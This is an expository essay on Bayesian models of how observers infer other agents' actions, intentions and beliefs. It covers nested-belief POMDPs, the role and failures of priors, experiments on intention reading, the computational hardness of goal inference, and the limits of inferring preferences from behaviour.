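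In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of participants said that it did. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points, but a 95% interval for 50 answers extends about 14 points either way, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is still evidence against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, since most participants would then have said that the agent preferred doughnuts.

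### Beliefs about beliefs

The students and diners in these studies have beliefs about trucks and restaurants, but not about other people's minds. But people often act on what they think others believe. For example, an agent may point at a pile of red bricks because it thinks its partner hasn't noticed they are running out. An observer can understand the gesture only by considering what the agent thinks the partner believes.

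*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) shows why this takes more than adding another variable to the chain. Zoe meets Ali in a bar and infers that he probably works nearby. The next evening she wants to meet him again, so she picks a bar near where she thinks he works. Her choice depends on her own inference, which can't be represented in a single Bayesian network, a fixed diagram of causes and effects like Pezzulo's chain. Anyone predicting Zoe's choice has to carry out her inference about Ali as part of their own.

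Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP does this by adding models of the other agent to the states of the world. These models have levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about the other agent's level-0 model, including what that agent believes and wants, and a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models. An observer of the food trucks needs only level 1, because the student isn't thinking about anyone else's beliefs.

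Suppose agents i and j are both playing the tiger game, and i knows that j has no idea where the tiger is. Agent i predicts that j will listen because j is so uncertain. After listening, j will assign a probability of 0.85 or 0.15 to the tiger being behind the left door, depending on which growl it hears. Agent i can't observe what j heard, so it keeps both possibilities and weights each by how likely it is given where the tiger might be. If i now hears a growl from the left, it assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being there, but only 0.745 to j also believing the tiger is probably on the left, because j may have misheard even if i did not.

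Keeping track of j's beliefs improves i's predictions. In one three-move version of the game, i calculates a probability of about 0.034 that j will open a door on its second move, while a planner that treats j as constant noise would put it at 0.2. The difference matters because opening a door moves the tiger to a random place, which makes earlier growls useless. Agent i also hears creaks when j opens a door, so it can tell when to start listening over again.

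To predict what j will do, i has to solve j's planning problem for every model of j it considers, and at higher levels each of those models contains further models to solve. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that with M models at each level, i has to solve on the order of Mˡ POMDPs at level l. With ten models at each level, that would be about 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3.

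Sampling reduces the computation at each level of nested beliefs, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of levels. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) extends the particle filter so that each particle contains a sampled belief of the other agent, which is itself a set of particles. With 500 particles per belief, a level-1 agent needs 500 particles, a level-2 agent 250,000 and a level-3 agent 125 million.

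*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) avoids the exponential growth by predicting the other agent as though it could see the whole state of the world. Prediction time then grows only linearly with the number of levels. This works well when the agents' senses are good. But an agent modelled this way can't be wrong about where the apple is, so the method can't represent the false beliefs that made the drawer hard to interpret.

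An agent has to stop at some level of nested beliefs, and may then fail to predict somebody who reasons at a higher level. It is difficult to tell how many levels people use, because a question about nested beliefs doesn't always require nested reasoning. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben thinks the apple is in the fridge, and it is in the fridge. A participant who is asked where Ann thinks Ben thinks the apple is can answer correctly by saying where it actually is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) cites research in which such shortcuts, which use only part of the chain of beliefs, inflated estimates of how well people reason about nested beliefs. A better test would give Ann, Ben and the participant different information, so that each shorter chain leads to a different answer.

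## What prior knowledge contributes and when it misleads

Every calculation so far has used probabilities the observer had before the agent moved, such as an even chance of either tower, or a 0.9 probability that someone who wants an all-red tower takes a red brick. These priors come from several sources and can be wrong in different ways.

### Kinds of prior

The simplest prior is a preference for certain actions, P(A). An observer who has watched the agent pick red on 70% of its turns can expect red again without knowing why. But P(A) is the sum of P(A|I) × P(I) over the possible intentions, so the 70% figure combines what the agent wants with how it goes about getting it. If the next game requires a blue tower, that figure is useless, but an observer who has learned separately that the agent rarely makes slips can still use that knowledge.

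The surroundings determine which actions are possible, since nobody can pick up a red brick when there are none left. They also make some intentions more likely. *Investigating the ability to read others' intentions using humanoid robots* gives the example of a person who reaches for a drawer when a closed bottle of wine is on the table. An observer would guess that the person is looking for a bottle opener, not a fork.

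P(I) and P(A|I) are also priors, and people seem to learn P(A|I) from experience with the agent. *You Said You Would!* found that the shifts in where people see a reaching hand were larger when the actor's statements were more reliable, and concludes that such learning lets people adapt to different individuals.

Reputation is prior knowledge about a particular agent. It can concern what the agent usually wants or does, and it may depend on the circumstances. A player with a reputation for "tit-for-tat" cooperates with people who cooperate and defects against people who defect. If half of the player's opponents cooperate, the player also cooperates half the time, so P(I) alone is uninformative, and the observer has to condition it on what the opponent did.

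The remaining kind of prior is the structure of the observer's model, such as the assumptions that actions serve intentions and that agents avoid unnecessary effort. *Perceptual teleology* (Hudson, McDonough and colleagues, 2018) reports that expecting others to act efficiently biases how people perceive those others' actions. A structural prior also determines which hypotheses the observer can consider, so further observations can't correct it the way they correct P(I).

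### What a stronger prior changes

In the original tower calculation, R and X were equally likely, and after the ambiguous reach P(red|o) was 0.647. Suppose the observer instead starts with P(R) = 0.9, perhaps because the agent built red towers in earlier games. Before the reach, the probability of red is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Multiplying by the likelihoods gives 0.498 for red and 0.068 for blue, so P(red|o) is 0.880 instead of 0.647.

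The change in P(R) makes no difference to an observer who already knows that the agent wants R. P(red|R, o) is 0.931 either way, because it depends on P(A|I) but not on P(R). If the red bricks are awkward to reach and an agent who wants R takes red only 70% of the time, P(red|R, o) falls to 0.778. So an observer who knows the plan still needs to know how reliably the agent carries it out.

The prior over intentions matters much less when the evidence is clear. Suppose the observation is 99 times as likely if the agent is taking red as if it is taking blue. P(red|o) is then 0.992 when P(R) is 0.5 and 0.998 when P(R) is 0.9. Raising P(R) still multiplies the odds of red by about four, as it did for the ambiguous reach, but the probability hardly changes because red is already nearly certain.

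### Experiments with likely and unlikely intentions

If people combine prior expectations with evidence in this way, they should rely more on those expectations when they can see less. Chambon, Domenech and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 30 people each (*What Are They Up To?*, 2011).

In the first experiment, participants watched clips of a hand lifting, rotating or moving a plain white object and pressed one of three keys to name the act. The researchers cut the clips 1,480, 1,560 or 1,640 milliseconds after the movement began. In a baseline session, the three acts were equally frequent. A second session alternated blocks of cut clips with blocks of longer, easy clips. One act made up 55% of the easy clips and the others 22% each, so participants could learn the prior from these blocks. The three acts remained equally frequent in the cut clips, which tested the prior's effect.

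In the second experiment, participants named the last act in a sequence of three that built one of three shapes. The researchers made one *shape* more frequent than the others. Several sequences could build each shape, and the cut clips used different sequences from the easy ones, so participants couldn't succeed by remembering which act usually came last. They had to combine the first two acts with the shape they expected.

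The other two experiments used a game between two players. In the simpler version, each player either moved an object to a central "bank" (cooperating) or rotated it in place (defecting). In the other version, the players took turns lining up three objects, and whether a move was cooperative depended on the arrangement it produced. Participants named the second player's act. In the second session, that player usually played tit-for-tat, but cooperation and defection remained equally frequent overall.

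The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the second session, for likely and then unlikely intentions.

| What participants had to infer | Shortest clips | Middle clips | Longest clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single act | 57.2 / 38.3 | 69.4 / 62.2 | 95.5 / 91.3 |
| Goal of three acts | 65.0 / 40.8 | 77.5 / 61.6 | 98.7 / 93.3 |
| Social intention, single act | 64.9 / 41.6 | 75.2 / 66.3 | 95.5 / 86.6 |
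| Social intention, sequence | 64.1 / 36.1 | 76.1 / 56.3 | 97.2 / 80.2 |

In every experiment the gap was widest for the shortest clips, as Bayes' rule predicts. The average gap across the three clip lengths was 10.1 percentage points for single acts, 15.2 for the goal of three acts, and 13.7 and 21.6 for the two social experiments. Chambon and colleagues found that priors had a significantly larger effect for goals of sequences than for single acts, and for social than for non-social intentions. They attribute the first difference to the many-to-one problem, which makes observers rely more on their expectations.

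The social difference is harder to interpret because participants favoured tit-for-tat before the researchers made it more frequent. In the baseline session of the second social experiment, they were already right 6.4 points more often, on average, when the player reciprocated. After subtracting the baseline gaps, the effect was 10.6 points for single social acts and 8.9 for single non-social acts, and 15.2 points for social sequences and 15.4 for non-social sequences. The frequencies shown in the experiment therefore had a similar average effect in both settings, and much of the extra social effect came from participants' prior expectation of reciprocity.

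On the longest clips, priors still had a larger effect in the social experiments than in the non-social ones. This could be because the movements in the social clips were less informative, since a Bayesian observer gives more weight to the prior when the evidence is weaker. Chambon and colleagues point out that overall accuracy was similar across the experiments, but participants chose between two answers in the social experiments and three in the others, which made guessing easier in the social ones. Even so, in the baseline session they named the act correctly on about 90% of the longest social clips, compared with about 95% of the longest non-social ones.

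Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2017), in *Neural coding of prior expectations in hierarchical intention inference*, repeated three of the four tasks in two brain-imaging experiments. Participants again relied more on priors when they saw less of the movement. The effect was larger for sequences than for single acts and for social than for non-social acts, though the interaction between social setting and visual evidence narrowly missed significance (p = .054). This time the same people did both tasks in each comparison, so differences between groups can't explain the results. But five of the paper's eight authors had also worked on the 2011 study, from which they adapted the tasks.

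### Changed inference or readier response

A prior could make people more accurate on likely intentions without changing what they infer, because they may just be readier to press the key for the expected answer. In the first of the 2011 experiments, participants answered 817 milliseconds after the shortest clips when the act was the likely one and 1,190 milliseconds after when it was not. They had also named the likely act most often during the easy clips, so a habit of pressing that key could explain part of the difference.

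A habit of this kind doesn't explain the other experiments, because the researchers kept the individual acts equally frequent. Participants who expected a certain shape or a reciprocating player had to press different keys on different trials, so they must have used their expectation to work out an answer. They may have done so only when the clip left them unsure.

Accuracy alone can't show whether observers are making a correct Bayesian inference or are just readier to give one response, because the two look very similar. Both change how much evidence an observer needs before choosing one answer over another. The prior has this effect without changing P(O|A), which measures how well the observed movement fits an action.

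Koul, Soriano and colleagues measured response times in *The kinematics that you do not expect*. They criticise experiments that cut clips at different points, because this changes both how much of the movement participants see and how long they have to process it. They instead showed whole reaches for a bottle, up to the moment the fingers touched it. They chose some reaches that contained information about whether the person would drink or pour and others that contained almost none.

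They analysed the answers with a drift diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. A prior could move the starting point closer to the expected answer. It could also change the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence accumulates towards an answer. When 19 participants watched the reaches without any cue, evidence accumulated towards the right answer for informative reaches, but the drift rate for uninformative reaches was indistinguishable from zero.

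Another 20 participants first saw a cue such as "to pour 80%", which was correct on 80% of trials. The best-fitting model let the cue affect both the starting point and the drift rate. After a wrong cue, the drift was towards the wrong answer for uninformative reaches, but informative reaches could override the cue.

The change in drift rate is evidence that the cue did more than prepare one finger before the reach began. It doesn't show that participants *saw* a different movement, since a continuing preference for the cued answer would also change the drift rate. This objection applies less to the hand-position experiments by McDonough and colleagues, because participants clicked on a location and had no key to press for the man's intention.

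### Learning priors from behaviour

An observer who meets a new agent has to learn its preferences and reliability, ideally within a few turns. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that does this with a hierarchical prior. Each agent has its own probabilities of choosing each object as its goal, and its own value of β, which sets how efficiently it moves. The observer starts with a distribution over these quantities and updates it after every trial.

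For two colours and choices the observer can see directly, the rule for preferences is simple. If all values of the preference are equally likely at first, then

P(next choice is red) = (1 + red choices so far) / (2 + all choices so far)

After eight red choices the probability of red is 9/10. An observer with a stronger initial expectation of balance might start as though the agent had already chosen each colour nine times. The same eight choices would raise the probability only to 18/28, or 0.643. When a different agent appears, the probability returns to 0.5, because in this model one agent's preferences are no evidence about another's.

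The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests models for expectations that psychologists have found in infants. In each episode, a model first sees eight trials of an agent's behaviour and then a test trial. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates a plausible test trial above an implausible one, so guessing would score 50%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rated a trial as less plausible if it greatly changed the inferred goal or efficiency, or if the model could not explain it well. They compared their results with three neural networks from the original benchmark paper.

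| Expectation tested | Hierarchical model | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents move efficiently | 96.0 | 88.8 |
| Agents keep their preferences | 99.7 | 48.3 |
| Different agents have different preferences | 99.2 | 50.3 |
| Agents choose goals they can reach | 99.7 | 81.6 |
| Agents take the steps needed to reach a goal | 98.5 | 79.9 |

The networks did slightly better on a few subtasks, but did no better than guessing on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute their model's success to its structural assumptions, which closely match what the benchmark tests. The model was also given the positions of agents and objects, so it did not have to extract them from images. The scores show that these priors are enough to learn an agent's preferences from eight trials, but not that a learner needs them built in.

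The growing network that Dindo and colleagues proposed in 2015 has less built in. Its designers fix two levels, with whole actions above and short pieces of movement below. When the network observes a new sequence, it calculates how well each existing action explains the sequence. It adds a new action if that would explain the sequence much better, and merges two actions if they explain it almost equally well.

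The network also keeps revising its probabilities:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × estimate from the latest observation

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old observations lose their influence. In a demonstration with a person handling objects, the network learned two actions and could detect when the person switched from approaching an object to grasping and moving it. Dindo and colleagues did not compare the network with one that learned its own levels, so the demonstration doesn't measure how much the fixed structure helped.

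People differ in how they use learned priors. Amoruso, Muratori and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual priors do not modulate action prediction in children with autism*, showed children videos in which certain actions usually occurred in certain contexts. The context did not influence the later predictions of children with autism. This result is consistent with weaker priors, but the children may instead have failed to learn the association, or learned it and not applied it.

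### How priors mislead

A base rate can be accurate for a group but wrong for the agent being observed. Chambon and colleagues list group stereotypes among the sources of social expectations. Suppose 90% of builders want red towers and the observer therefore sets P(R) to 0.9, but this builder wants X. After the ambiguous reach, the observer gives red a probability of 0.880, whereas somebody who knew the builder's intention would give it 0.273. Seeing the builder take a blue brick would lower P(R) to 0.529. An ambiguous reach that favours blue by 0.6 to 0.4 would lower it only to 0.871, so an observer can keep relying on a stereotype despite a good deal of weak evidence against it.

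Base rates also go out of date. If the agent has picked 80 red bricks in a row and then switches permanently to blue, an observer who counts every turn equally must see 80 blue bricks before the probability of red falls to 0.5. An observer who uses the updating rule from the growing network with η = 0.1 puts it below 0.5 after seven blue bricks, but also overreacts to slips, since a single blue brick can lower the probability of red by a tenth.

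Participants in the 2011 experiments were in a similar position, since the likely act made up 55% of the easy clips but only a third of the cut clips in the test. But relying on the learned rate didn't make them noticeably less accurate overall. For single acts on the shortest clips, average accuracy was 43.1% in the baseline session and 44.6% in the second. The prior mainly changed which clips they got right, though practice may have hidden a small drop in accuracy.

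People may also assume that others want what they want. This is partly reasonable, because an observer's own preference is evidence about what people in general prefer. Under the counting rule above, an observer who knows only that they would choose red should assign a probability of 2/3 to another person choosing red. To reach 0.9, they would need eight people who all chose red. The mistake is to treat one's own choice like a large sample, or to keep relying on it after watching the other person choose.

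Counting the same evidence twice makes an observer too confident, even if the evidence is good. Suppose the bricks already in the tower raise the odds of R from even to 9 to 1. If the observer uses the same bricks again when interpreting the reach, the odds become 81 to 1, and P(R) is 0.988 instead of 0.9. P(red|o) rises only from 0.880 to 0.925, because it can't exceed 0.931, so the observer may not notice the error when predicting the next brick. The observer makes the same mistake if a friend who watched the same turns says the agent is building a red tower and the observer treats this as new evidence.

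The drift towards the cued answer in the experiment by Koul and colleagues could be an error of this kind, although they do not describe it that way. An 80% cue gives starting odds of 4 to 1, and an uninformative reach should not change them. If the cue also makes each of five glimpses of the hand seem 1.2 times as likely under the expected intention as under the alternative, the odds grow to about 10 to 1. But giving the cue more weight over time can be sensible when some reaches are more informative than others. If the observer is still undecided after watching for a while, the reach is probably uninformative, so the cue is more reliable than the movement.

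The hardest error to correct is giving the true intention a prior probability of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the result stays at zero whatever the agent does. Suppose an observer thinks the agent either wants red bricks or doesn't care about colour, but it wants blue ones and takes them 90% of the time. After ten blue bricks in a row, the observer is almost certain that the agent doesn't care, and predicts another blue brick with a probability of only 0.5. If the observer had started with a probability of 0.01 that the agent wants blue, and divided the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, that probability would now be 0.88, and the predicted probability of another blue brick would be 0.85.

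Simplifications that seem harmless can give a goal zero probability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model removes every goal the agent can't reach and rescales the probabilities of the others, on the assumption that the agent knows which goals are out of reach. An agent who doesn't know that a box is locked may still walk towards the red bricks inside it, and the observer would have to attribute the walk to some other goal.

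The observer can also be wrong to assume that there is an intention at all. Chambon and colleagues note that people readily see moving geometrical figures as interacting socially, and Dindo and colleagues mention that people attribute intentions to balls and clouds. If every hypothesis includes an intention, the observer will find the best-fitting intention even for a brick that rolled off the table by itself. The observer can prevent this by reserving some probability for "no intention" and "some other intention", but then has to decide what each predicts.

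## How hard each inference is to compute, and what observation cannot settle

An observer with sensible priors can still fail to work out what an agent wants, for two unrelated reasons. There may be too many combinations of goals to examine in the time available, a problem that a faster observer would handle better. Or several hypotheses may predict exactly the same behaviour, so that no amount of computation would help.

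### Several goals at once

The agents in the maze experiments pursued one goal at a time, but people often pursue several at once. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble. He searches the kitchen, rejects a sour apple and eats a candy bar. She infers that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. He might have had other goals too, such as seeing how many bars were left or pretending he hadn't heard her ask him to clean his room.

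If an agent can have or lack each possible goal independently of the others, every additional goal doubles the number of combinations. Ten goals have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have 1,048,576. An observer who could check a million combinations per second would need about a second for 20 goals, but about 36 years for 50.

The problem becomes hard when actions depend on several goals at once. The boy may open a cupboard because he wants a biscuit, wants a glass, or doesn't want to go back to his room. If each goal affected only its own action, the observer could settle 20 goals one at a time, considering 40 possibilities instead of about a million, so the number of combinations doesn't by itself make the problem hard.

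### Why goal inference is NP-hard

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 20, n² is 400, while the exponential 2ⁿ is over a million. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer, even if finding that proof takes a long time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, but most mathematicians believe none does. If they are right, no method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, though many individual cases may still be easy.

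In a paper with the same title as the thesis, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues proved that finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard, even if every goal, action and state has only two possible values. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-hard. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each on at most three yes-or-no variables, such as "G1 is true, or G2 is false, or G3 is false". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies all the conditions.

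The proof turns any such puzzle into a case of goal inference:

1. Each variable becomes a goal that the agent may or may not have.
2. Each condition becomes an action. The agent performs it with probability 1 if its goals satisfy the condition, and with probability 0 otherwise.
3. The state of the world records whether the agent has performed every action so far.
4. The observer sees that the agent performed them all.

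Any combination of goals that violates a condition now has zero probability. A fast method for finding the most probable combination would therefore also find a solution to the puzzle whenever there is one. The paper's illustration has five goals and two conditions, which each rule out 4 different combinations of the 32, leaving 24. This example is easy to work out by hand, but with hundreds of goals and overlapping conditions, every known method can require an exponentially long search.

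### Which restrictions make it easier

Blokpoel and colleagues then asked which restrictions on the situation guarantee that a fast method exists.

| Restriction | Does it guarantee fast inference? |
|---|---|
| Only two values per goal, action and state | No |
| Few observations | No |
| Many observations | No |
| Few goals at once | Yes |
| One combination of goals is highly probable | Yes, according to the proofs |

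With few goals, the observer can try every combination. The maze models of Baker and colleagues are also tractable, because their structure lets an observer work through a path of any length while considering at most six variables at a time.

The proof for many observations adds actions that have nothing to do with the agent's goals, so it shows only that a large number of observations isn't enough to make the inference easy. Informative observations could still help. The proof for few observations encodes the whole puzzle in a single action. It assumes that the observer has a compact rule for that action's probability, because a table of the probability under every combination of goals would be exponentially long.

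A high posterior probability does not guarantee that a combination of goals can be found quickly. If a puzzle has exactly one solution, the matching combination of goals has a posterior probability of 1, but no known method always finds it quickly. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, cite a proof that finding an explanation with a posterior of at least q is NP-hard for any q between 0 and 1. A high probability helps if the observer can discard the alternatives before settling every goal.

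van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011), in *Intentional communication*, extended the analysis to agents who are trying to communicate something while also pursuing other goals. An example is a driver who signals to another driver that his lights are off while trying to stay on route. Even if the message is nearly unambiguous, the receiver may face an intractable problem, because calculating its probability requires summing over every combination of the driver's other goals. The inference becomes tractable if the driver has few other goals and either the message is clear or there are few things to communicate.

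These results assume that the observer can see every relevant action and state. They don't cover cases where a hand is hidden behind a box, or where the observer hasn't yet worked out which goals are relevant.

### Approximation and easy cases

Kwisthout and colleagues point out that finding a combination with *nearly* the highest probability is also NP-hard in general, so the problem remains hard even if people only approximate Bayesian inference. Suppose only one of the 1,048,576 combinations fits the agent's actions, and an observer draws 500 particles at random. The chance that they include the right combination is about 1 in 2,100. Drawing more particles would help, but the number needed doubles with each additional goal.

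Particle filters nevertheless often work well in practice. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that such methods are fast on problems with a helpful structure, but that this success doesn't extend to all problems. An observer who uses an approximation therefore still needs the problem to have that structure.

Inferring goals may well be easy to compute in everyday situations. Blokpoel argues that people probably pursue only a handful of goals at once, partly because planning for many would be hard for them too. People can also make their goals easier to infer by sticking to a shared task. He predicts that observers will become slow or inaccurate when an agent has many goals and no combination of them stands out. Testing this would be useful, but a failed prediction wouldn't necessarily refute the Bayesian model, since some other restriction could be making the inference easy. The speed of human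 observers also doesn't show that they solve the Bayesian problem, because they might be using a simpler rule that usually gives the same answer.

### Proposing goals from cues

An observer can avoid listing every goal by letting the agent's actions suggest a few. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models an observer who does this in a game of spelling words with blocks. Earlier versions of the game gave observers a short list of possible words. In this one, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 possibilities.

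The model proposes words that complete what the agent has spelled so far, using statistics of which letters tend to occur together. It then uses inverse planning to check whether an agent aiming for each word would have moved the blocks that way. For example, when the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", the model proposes "pink". If the agent next puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to move the "t" again to reach the "p".

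Each proposed word receives the weight

weight = P(word and observed actions) / Q(word)

where Q is the probability that the cue suggests the word. (The full version also includes the simulated plan.) Dividing by Q stops the model from favouring a word just because it comes to mind easily. If two words are equally common and explain the actions equally well, but the cue suggests one with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.1, the first will appear six times as often, with a sixth of the weight each time. The model keeps a limited number of candidates and adds new proposals after every action.

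Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the model with 100 people, each of whom guessed words in 8 of 16 scenarios. They compared people's guesses with those from the model, from exact inference over all possible words, and from the letter cues alone. Their overlap score is 0 if two sets of guesses have nothing in common and 1 if they match perfectly. The ranges below cover versions of the model with 2 to 50 candidates.

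| | People | Exact inference | Cues and planning | Cues only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with people's guesses | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.34–0.35 | 0.30–0.32 |
| Overlap when planning rules out some cued words | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.36–0.39 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Average probability of the true word | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.13–0.14 |

The figures for people in the first two rows come from comparing one half of the participants with the other. The combined model resembled people most closely overall when it kept only two candidates. Like people, it tended to stick with misleading early guesses. In one scenario, the first moves suggested "atom" and "custom", and participants kept favouring these words after the agent had started to spell "mother".

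The combined model has a real but modest advantage, and it still matched people less well than they matched each other. The researchers excluded 139 of the 800 responses because participants added guesses without ever removing any. They treated this as a failure to follow the instructions, but some of these participants may have seen no reason to rule anything out. Since the model predicts that people discard guesses, excluding these responses could have made its fit look better.

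Letter patterns are also unusually good cues, because a partial word greatly narrows down the possible words. An open fridge narrows down the possible goals less. Cues don't remove the worst case either, because the observer may never propose the agent's true goal if nothing the agent has done so far points to it.

### What an agent wants and how well it pursues it

An observer with unlimited computation who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation still can't determine what it wants without making assumptions about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. Any reward function can produce any behaviour with a suitable planner, because the planner can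 ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour.

Three agents could each take a red brick instead of a blue one:

- One values red at +1 and blue at −1, and always chooses the best option.
- One values red at −1 and blue at +1, and always chooses the worst option.
- One values both at 0, and takes red out of habit.

Occasional slips don't help to tell the first two apart. In the corridor example, the choice probabilities depended on β multiplied by the value of each step, so reversing the sign of both leaves them unchanged. An agent who wants red with β = 1 steps left with probability 0.881, and so does an agent who wants blue with β = −1.

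The two hypotheses always make the same predictions, so no observation changes the odds between them. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about theories in general, and adds that which theory is right makes no difference to prediction. Which of these two hypotheses is right does matter to an observer who wants to give the agent the brick it would like, because they imply opposite colours.

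A preference for simpler hypotheses does not rule out the agent that always chooses worst, however contrived that agent may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and reversing both adds very little to the program. Another of the simplest descriptions is that the agent wants to do whatever it does.

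They also argue that a realistic description of a person is more complicated than these descriptions. For instance, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the realistic description is a single symbol.

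If we assume that agents usually act in ways that serve their wants, we can rule out an agent that always chooses the worst action by its own wants. Inverse planning makes this assumption by keeping β positive. We can also break the tie with an assumption about the wants themselves, such as that people prefer not to be hurt.

Extra data help only when combined with such assumptions. If the observer knows that the agent wants red, and the agent steps towards red 88 times out of 100, then β must be about 1. The observer can use this value when the agent's goal is unknown, but only by assuming that the agent is equally rational in both situations. Asking the agent what it wants also requires an assumption, because an agent that always chooses the worst action might choose its answer in the same way.

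Subtler cases are harder to settle by assumption. Alice's stop at the doughnut shop can be explained by preference or by temptation, and both explanations treat her as roughly rational, so assuming rough rationality doesn't decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They conclude that when people agree about what somebody wants, they must share assumptions that they could not have learned from observation alone.

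### Ambiguity about rational agents

An observer who knows how rational the agent is still can't determine exactly what it wants. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that, even if the observer also knows how actions change the world and how much the agent discounts future rewards, behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "potential", a quantity that depends on the agent's state.

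For example, suppose an agent gains 3 points whenever it enters the kitchen and loses 3 whenever it leaves. If it doesn't discount future rewards, and all its errands start and end elsewhere, the gains and losses cancel out, so the agent will take the same routes as one that is indifferent to the kitchen. An observer can adopt a convention that selects one of the equivalent rewards, but the convention doesn't reveal which one the agent has.

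Observing an agent in new situations can reveal more. If some errands ended in the kitchen, the first agent would keep its 3 points and favour those errands. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observing an agent in environments with sufficiently different dynamics lets an observer apply the inferred reward to new environments, even if the observer hasn't fully identified it. However, no variety of environments would distinguish the agent that always chooses best from its mirror image.

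A reward that predicts how the agent will respond to others may be enough. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) adopts this weaker aim for games in which one player responds to another, but finds that even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies. In the tower game, an observer who has watched the agent respond to only one partner may not know how it would respond to a partner who builds differently.

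Different combinations of beliefs and desires can also still explain the same behavior. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that the inferred reward may reflect beliefs and constraints that the model omits.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far the behaviour of an agent, such as an AI system, identifies its model of the world. Suppose an agent always takes red bricks from the box on the left, which has a red label. It may believe that the left box holds red bricks, or that the red label marks them. Both beliefs lead to the same behaviour until somebody swaps the boxes. The paper therefore examines which actions remain possible after such a change, without assigning them probabilities.

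The table below compares the four inferences for a five-brick tower with two colours, 32 possible patterns and 16 possible beliefs about the boxes. The computation figures are for a direct calculation that considers every hypothesis.

| Inference | Inputs | Main assumptions | Cost | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A\|O) | The current movement and a prior over actions | The observer knows what each possible action looks like | 2 hypotheses, or an average over 32 patterns if the prior comes from intentions | Actions with the same visible effects |
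| P(A\|I, O) | The current movement, the intention and P(A\|I) | The observer has the right intention and knows how reliably the agent carries it out | 2 hypotheses | Slips, and actions that look alike and serve the intention equally well |
| P(I\|O) | Actions, surroundings and a prior over intentions | The agent is roughly rational and knows its surroundings | 32 hypotheses, each requiring a plan; doubles with each extra yes-or-no goal | Intentions that lead to the same actions; wants and rationality |
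| P(B, I\|O) | Actions, surroundings, what the agent could see, and a joint prior over beliefs and intentions | The agent updates its beliefs sensibly and acts on them | 512 hypotheses, each requiring a plan under uncertainty; more with nested beliefs | All the ambiguity in P(I\|O), plus different beliefs and desires that lead to the same actions |

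## Predicting a partner from a shared task

Two people who build a tower together have an advantage over an observer watching a stranger, because each wants the other to understand. They can agree on a pattern in advance, and either can reach for a brick in a way that makes the choice obvious. Pezzulo's third expression, P(A|SR), applies to such partners. SR stands for the beliefs, intentions and actions on which they are aligned. They don't need to share everything, and they may have different ideas of what they share.

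Pezzulo argues that partners can then predict each other without first estimating the true state of the world or of each other's minds. Each partner only has to work out what a sensible builder of this tower would do next. People need some picture of the task to choose their own bricks, and they can use the same picture to predict which bricks their partner will choose, so they don't need a separate model of the partner.

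### What an agreement is worth

Suppose the partners have agreed on the all-red tower, R, and the agent wants it. As before, the agent takes red with probability 0.9. P(A|SR) is then P(A|I) for the agreed intention, and it doesn't depend on the agent's movement.

| What the observer uses | Probability of red | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The ambiguous reach | 0.647 | 0.937 |
| The agreement | 0.900 | 0.469 |
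| The agreement and the reach | 0.931 | 0.362 |

The last row is P(A|I, O) with the intention agreed instead of inferred, so the agreement adds no new kind of evidence. Once the partners have agreed, the observer loses little by not watching the agent's hand and can use the time to choose the next brick.

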